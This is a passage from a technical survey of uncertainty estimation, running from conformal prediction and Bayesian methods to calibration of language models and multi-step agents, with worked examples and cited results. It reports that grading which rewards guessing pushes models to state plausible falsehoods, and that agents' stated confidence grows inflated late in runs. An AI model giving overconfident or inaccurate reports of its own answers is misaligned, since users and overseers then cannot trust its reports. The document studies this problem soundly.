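The Bayesian guarantee is the most useful of the three and rests on the strongest assumptions. If the model of change is wrong, as it was for the sensor whose true value jumped, the interval can miss every time while growing narrower. ACI would widen the interval within a few rounds of misses but leave it centred on the outdated estimate. A Bayesian filter that updates the estimate can therefore work well with an ACI rule that sets the width.

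A probabilistic network can supply the score for this. If it predicts a mean $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $v(x)$, developers can use

$$s(x,y)=\frac{|y-m(x)|}{v(x)}$$

and the interval runs from $m(x)-q\,v(x)$ to $m(x)+q\,v(x)$. Suppose the network predicts 10 for two inputs, with a standard deviation of 1 for a familiar one and 3 for an unfamiliar one. A threshold of 2 gives intervals of 8 to 12 and 4 to 16. If the network's standard deviations were all half as large as they should be, the threshold would settle at twice its value and the intervals would come out the same. Conformal prediction corrects the overall scale, while the network decides which inputs get the wider intervals.

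This division of labour suits deep ensembles, which ranked their errors correctly in the tests by Lawal and colleagues but made the intervals too narrow. Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method for regression, sometimes reached full coverage under the hardest shifts, but only with intervals twice as wide as the target's range. The tests detected no systematic difference in how the methods ranked under those shifts, so a conformal correction based only on the original data did not make up for missing labels from the new conditions.

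Some decisions need more than a single interval. An engineer, for example, may want the probability that a load exceeds each of several limits. A Bayesian predictive distribution provides these probabilities directly. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, construct a conformal counterpart that gives a lower and an upper value for each probability. Like weighted conformal prediction, it requires weights that describe the shift, but it also allows for errors in estimating them. In their experiments, the gap between the lower and upper values widened under stronger shifts and narrowed as the sample grew.

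## Uncertainty in language models and agents that adapt

Conformal prediction, like most of the methods before it, assumes that the possible answers are classes or numbers, but a large language model answers in free text. It writes one token at a time, drawing each from a softmax distribution over its vocabulary. Its probabilities therefore describe the next token, but users want to know whether the finished answer is right, and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

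Language models also adapt in more ways than image networks do. Developers change the weights by fine-tuning on new examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The model's behaviour also depends on the text in its prompt, so a temperature fitted on one kind of prompt may be wrong for another, even if the weights stay fixed.

### Estimating confidence in a written answer

The simplest estimate multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

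$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Multiplying the token probabilities takes no extra computation, but it penalises longer answers. Five tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.77, and twenty give 0.36, although the longer answer may be just as correct. Averaging the log-probabilities per token reduces this effect without removing it. The operator also needs access to the probabilities, which most leading commercial models do not consistently provide, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*.

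The probability of a single wording can also understate a language model's confidence in an answer. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2. No wording gets more than 0.5, but the answer they share has a total probability of 1.

Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, measures uncertainty over meanings instead. The program samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same, for example by asking a second model whether each answer implies the other. It then takes the entropy over the groups. Suppose five samples for the capital of Australia are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Sydney, I believe". They form one group of three and one of two, so the semantic entropy is

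$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.67$$

Treating the five wordings as five different answers would give an entropy of 1.61. That value would be the same if all five had meant Canberra, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

Semantic entropy is also zero if the model makes the same mistake every time. With five samples, an alternative answer with a probability of 20% fails to appear a third of the time. Drawing five samples takes five times the computation of drawing one, which is acceptable for a short answer but not for an agent. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and exchanging messages. Grouping equivalent samples is also harder for agents. In their review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, which includes its own experiments, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences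 in the task. For example, two different commands may delete the same file.

Stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model for the probability that its answer is correct, takes less computation. It works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates this number as text, and nothing in the method ties it to the network's internal probabilities. Oh and colleagues also warn that stated confidence becomes inflated as an agent's context fills with noisy material.

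### Distributions over a low-rank adapter

Bayesian methods become more affordable if they cover only a small part of the model. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights. Developers can train several such adapters from different random starts and average their predictions, as in a deep ensemble, while storing the large model once. They can also fit a Laplace or variational posterior to $A$ and $B$. A full covariance matrix for this one correction would still take about 17 gigabytes, so they need further approximations.

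The product $BA$ causes the same problem as the two-weight network, where Laplace sampling underfit. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the correction unchanged, so the good solutions lie along a curve, and samples from a Gaussian fall off it. Linearising the predictions avoids the problem here too.

An adapter's posterior captures only the uncertainty that the fine-tuning data left unresolved. If the frozen model has learned a wrong date, adapters trained on unrelated documents will probably all repeat it. Lin and colleagues describe these methods as stand-ins for a posterior over the whole model, which nobody has. Treating the released model as the only possible one would set the epistemic part of the entropy to zero and attribute all the uncertainty to noise.

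### What post-training does to confidence

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text by minimising the log score, which rewards probabilities that match how often each token actually occurs. Post-training then adjusts the model to produce answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, and these rewards usually do not depend on the model's probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 has the best-known example of post-training making calibration worse. The pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to its accuracy, and post-training widened the gap. Lin and colleagues cite other studies in which training on human preferences also made models less calibrated and their stated confidence more exaggerated.

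A small bias in the reward is enough to make a model sound overconfident. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and confident wording earns another 0.1, whether or not the answer is right. The model then gets the highest reward by always sounding certain. If the reward instead subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence, the best policy would be to state the true probability that the answer is correct.

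A more capable model can be worse calibrated. Lin and colleagues gave the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, to agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The Gemini agent succeeded on 71.7% of the questions and the Qwen agent on 65.7%, but the calibration error of the Gemini agent's stated confidence was 24.8%, about twice the Qwen agent's 12.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two models differ in many other ways.

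### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both stages of training push models towards plausible false statements. For pretraining, they relate writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model misclassifies a share $e$ of them, the share of its own statements that are false is at least

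$$2e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The term $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues expect to be small after pretraining. If nothing in the training data reveals people's birthdays, $e$ is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so almost all the birthdays the model gives will be wrong.

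They also rederive an earlier result about arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would model the text very poorly. The bound applies to pretrained models, so post-training could in principle teach them to abstain.

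Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the fact that models still guess after post-training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of them right and scores 70, although it also makes 30 false statements. If each wrong answer costs $k$ points, guessing pays only when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

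$$p-k(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. In the example, a penalty of 1 would lower the guessing model's score to 40 and leave the other model's score at 60.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., Nature, 2026) proposes changing such tests to use "open rubrics", where the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. The tests would then also measure whether a model abstains more often when the penalty is larger.

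*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested incentives directly with reinforcement learning that also rewards "I don't know". Moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. This supports the claim that rewards affect guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial products comes from public tests. Grading also explains only why a model answers when unsure, which it could do every time even if its internal probabilities were accurate.

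### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. One influential explanation of this in-context learning is that the model performs Bayes' rule implicitly. Pretraining gives it a prior over possible tasks $t$, the examples $D$ in the prompt update that prior, and the prediction averages over the tasks:

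$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_t p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid D)$$

Suppose a model has to label reviews A or B, using labelled examples in its prompt. It assigns a prior probability of 90% to A meaning "positive" and 10% to the reverse, and assumes that each label has an 80% chance of being correct. Each example that fits the reverse meaning multiplies the odds of that meaning by four. Two such examples raise its probability to 64%, and three raise it to 88%. If language models worked this way, a few labelled examples in the prompt could correct for a concept shift that unlabelled inputs would never reveal.

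Xie and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2021 and proved it for an idealised case in which the training text comes from a mixture of hidden topics. They also produced in-context learning in small networks trained on artificial text. These results show that in-context learning can arise from Bayesian prediction, but not that it does so in large commercial models.

A Bayesian learner must also meet conditions that researchers can test. If the order of the examples carries no information, changing it must not change the prediction. The learner must also not change its average prediction by reading data that it generated itself. After 7 heads in ten flips, the coin model gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it simulates another flip and updates on the result, its next prediction is 9/13 after heads and 8/13 after tails, and the average is still

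$$\frac23\cdot\frac{9}{13}+\frac13\cdot\frac{8}{13}=\frac23$$

In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes tested this condition on large language models and found violations. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more examples at the rate Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. It may still resemble Bayesian updating closely enough to give good predictions, but an operator can't assume that a model's confidence grows correctly as its context grows. This matters especially for agents, because much of their context is text they wrote themselves.

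### Requests that leave something out

When a user asks a vague question, the information needed to clarify it is missing from both the model's weights and its training data. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the division of uncertainty into aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) does not suit this situation. Given only the conversation so far, the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the agent can ask a question, which makes it epistemic. If the user can't answer, it becomes aleatoric again. The label therefore depends on whether the agent will keep asking questions.

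Kirchhof and colleagues propose three lines of research instead. The first concerns underspecified requests, where the task or some necessary detail is missing. If a request could equally well mean two tasks, and the agent would do either one correctly 95% of the time, its chance of satisfying the user is 47.5%. More training data would not raise this chance much. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, were ambiguous.

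The second proposal is to study when an agent should ask a clarifying question. Too many questions drive the user away, while too few leave the agent relying on hidden assumptions. In one cited test, the best model recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That model was GPT-3.5, which much more capable models have since replaced.

Their third proposal is for the model to express uncertainty in words, explaining which possibilities remain, why they remain, and what would settle the question. The explanation has to reflect the model's actual probabilities, because a model can also repeat a plausible list of alternatives from similar texts it has seen.

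Kirchhof and colleagues accept several objections. The old terms remain useful in training, for instance when choosing which examples to label. Numbers are better than explanations when another program has to act on them, because it can easily apply a threshold. In a standardised setting such as customer service, a model could learn which questions to ask from past conversations, though it might then ask for something the user has already said.

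Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, prefer to keep the term and widen it. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce, where the experiment may be a question to the user or a search as well as more training. For an answer $Y$, a request $x$ and an unknown piece of context $C$, the expected reduction is

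$$I(Y;C\mid x)=H(Y\mid x)-\mathbb E_{c}\big[H(Y\mid x,c)\big]$$

This is the mutual information used in active learning, with the context in place of the weights. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes. If the agent has the opening hours but doesn't know whether the user means Friday or Saturday, which have different closing times, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and asking which day removes all of it. If the agent knows the day but considers two closing times equally plausible, the entropy is also 0.69 nats, but asking about the day removes none of it. The agent can remove it by checking the museum's website.

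The two positions differ mainly in vocabulary. In both, the classification depends on what the agent can do next, and the agent should act on its uncertainty instead of only reporting it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues offer the more usable rule, since an agent can weigh the expected reduction in uncertainty from each action against the resources it requires. But the model has to simulate the answers it might receive. If it has never encountered a certain kind of user, its simulation may leave out the interpretation that this user intended.

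### Uncertainty along a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before the final answer, and their uncertainty changes on the way. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured three quantities at every token: the entropy of the next-token distribution, the value $p(1-p)$ for the chosen token's probability $p$, and an approximate epistemic variance,

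$$\text{Var}_\theta[p]\approx\|\nabla_\theta\,p\|^2$$

The third measures how much small changes in the weights would change $p$. It treats all weights as independent and equally uncertain, apart from a constant factor. They calculated each quantity for both the next token and the final answer. They summarised each series by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used the resulting 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right.

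On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Self-Certainty, an earlier method that averages over the whole chain, ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. In the best case, the first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.80, so a program could abandon a doubtful attempt early. Results on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, ranged from 0.52, barely above chance, to 0.80. The classifier needs labelled attempts from the same model and task, so an operator would probably have to refit it after an update.

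In wrong attempts, uncertainty about the next token was generally higher throughout and, in most cases, fell less steeply. But measured epistemic uncertainty about the final answer was lower when that answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers were closer to the models' training data. If so, a system that requests help only when epistemic uncertainty is high would miss many of its mistakes.

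### How confidence changes over an agent's steps

Uncertainty estimates that work for single answers are much less informative about whole tasks. Oh and colleagues tested three of them on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent talks to a user and changes database records. They averaged each estimate over a run and measured how well the average separated successful runs from failed ones.

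| Model and domain | Success rate | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, token entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only the GPT-4.1 results on telecom showed a statistically significant correlation with success. Average uncertainty fell during both successful and failed runs, and late in the telecom runs it fell more sharply in those that failed. An agent's growing certainty may therefore mean only that it has settled on a plan.

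Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step to estimate the probability that the whole task would succeed. They used HotpotQA and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The next table gives stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, at early and late steps.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
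| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four agents became more overconfident as their runs went on, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 observations. Long runs mostly fail. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps and in 13% of those that reached the limit of six. Its stated confidence did not fall enough to reflect the lower success rate.

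The number of steps taken so far is therefore a useful predictor by itself. The table below compares it with the agents' own estimates, giving calibration error in per cent and then AUROC. The recalibrated version replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level, without reversing the order of any two values.

| Estimate | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld |
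|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 12.5 / 0.59 | 20.9 / 0.53 | 65.0 / 0.29 |
| Same, recalibrated | 2.8 / 0.59 | 0.8 / 0.55 | under 0.1 / 0.50 |
| Product of step confidences | 8.4 / 0.63 | 19.3 / 0.73 | 9.3 / 0.66 |
| Step number alone | 4.6 / 0.56 | 2.1 / 0.76 | 0.9 / 0.77 |

On ALFWorld, the step number was a better predictor than stated confidence on both measures. The Llama agent was more confident during runs that failed than during runs that succeeded, so its AUROC was well below 0.5. Recalibration turned its estimate into an almost constant forecast, which was perfectly calibrated but useless for telling successful runs from failed ones. On HotpotQA, recalibration made the overall error small but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged, because it applied the same correction to early and late steps.

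Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability that a whole run succeeds, even if every step is perfectly calibrated, because the steps may depend on each other. If an agent takes two steps and each succeeds half the time, the product is 1/4. But if the same coin flip decides both steps, the agent succeeds half the time, and if one step needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in the Qwen runs on ALFWorld, counting a step as correct if it did not lengthen the shortest known plan to the goal. Multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of the runs had no errors by then because errors were concentrated in certain runs.

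Overconfidence in single steps can matter more than dependence between steps. If an agent states 90% confidence at each of four independent steps but is right 70% of the time, multiplying its stated confidences gives a 66% chance of success, when the true chance is 24%. In an experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that calibration errors of 16–20% per question grew to 36–53% for the chain. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) avoids multiplying step confidences by training a calibrator on signals from the entire run. This requires labelled runs, and an estimate made at the end of a run is too late to prevent a harmful action.

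In the affected ALFWorld runs, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Average confidence in the mistaken action was about 0.85 for both models. The agents later returned to their earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of these runs, but completed the task in 10% or fewer. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the steps spent undoing the damage, although difficult tasks probably also cause more errors and more failures.

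An operator deciding whether to step in needs to know how much intervening would help, as well as the probability of failure. Two runs may be equally likely to fail, but asking the user a short question might save one, while in the other the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file. Lin and colleagues describe a proposal to estimate how much each possible intervention would improve the outcome, but researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure that improvement.

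These experiments follow agents through one task at a time. An agent that keeps a memory may save a wrong conclusion from one task without its uncertainty, then treat it as a fact in the next. One remedy would be for every component to pass on a probability distribution with its output, and for the next component to combine that distribution with its own using Bayes' rule. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found no agent that does this.
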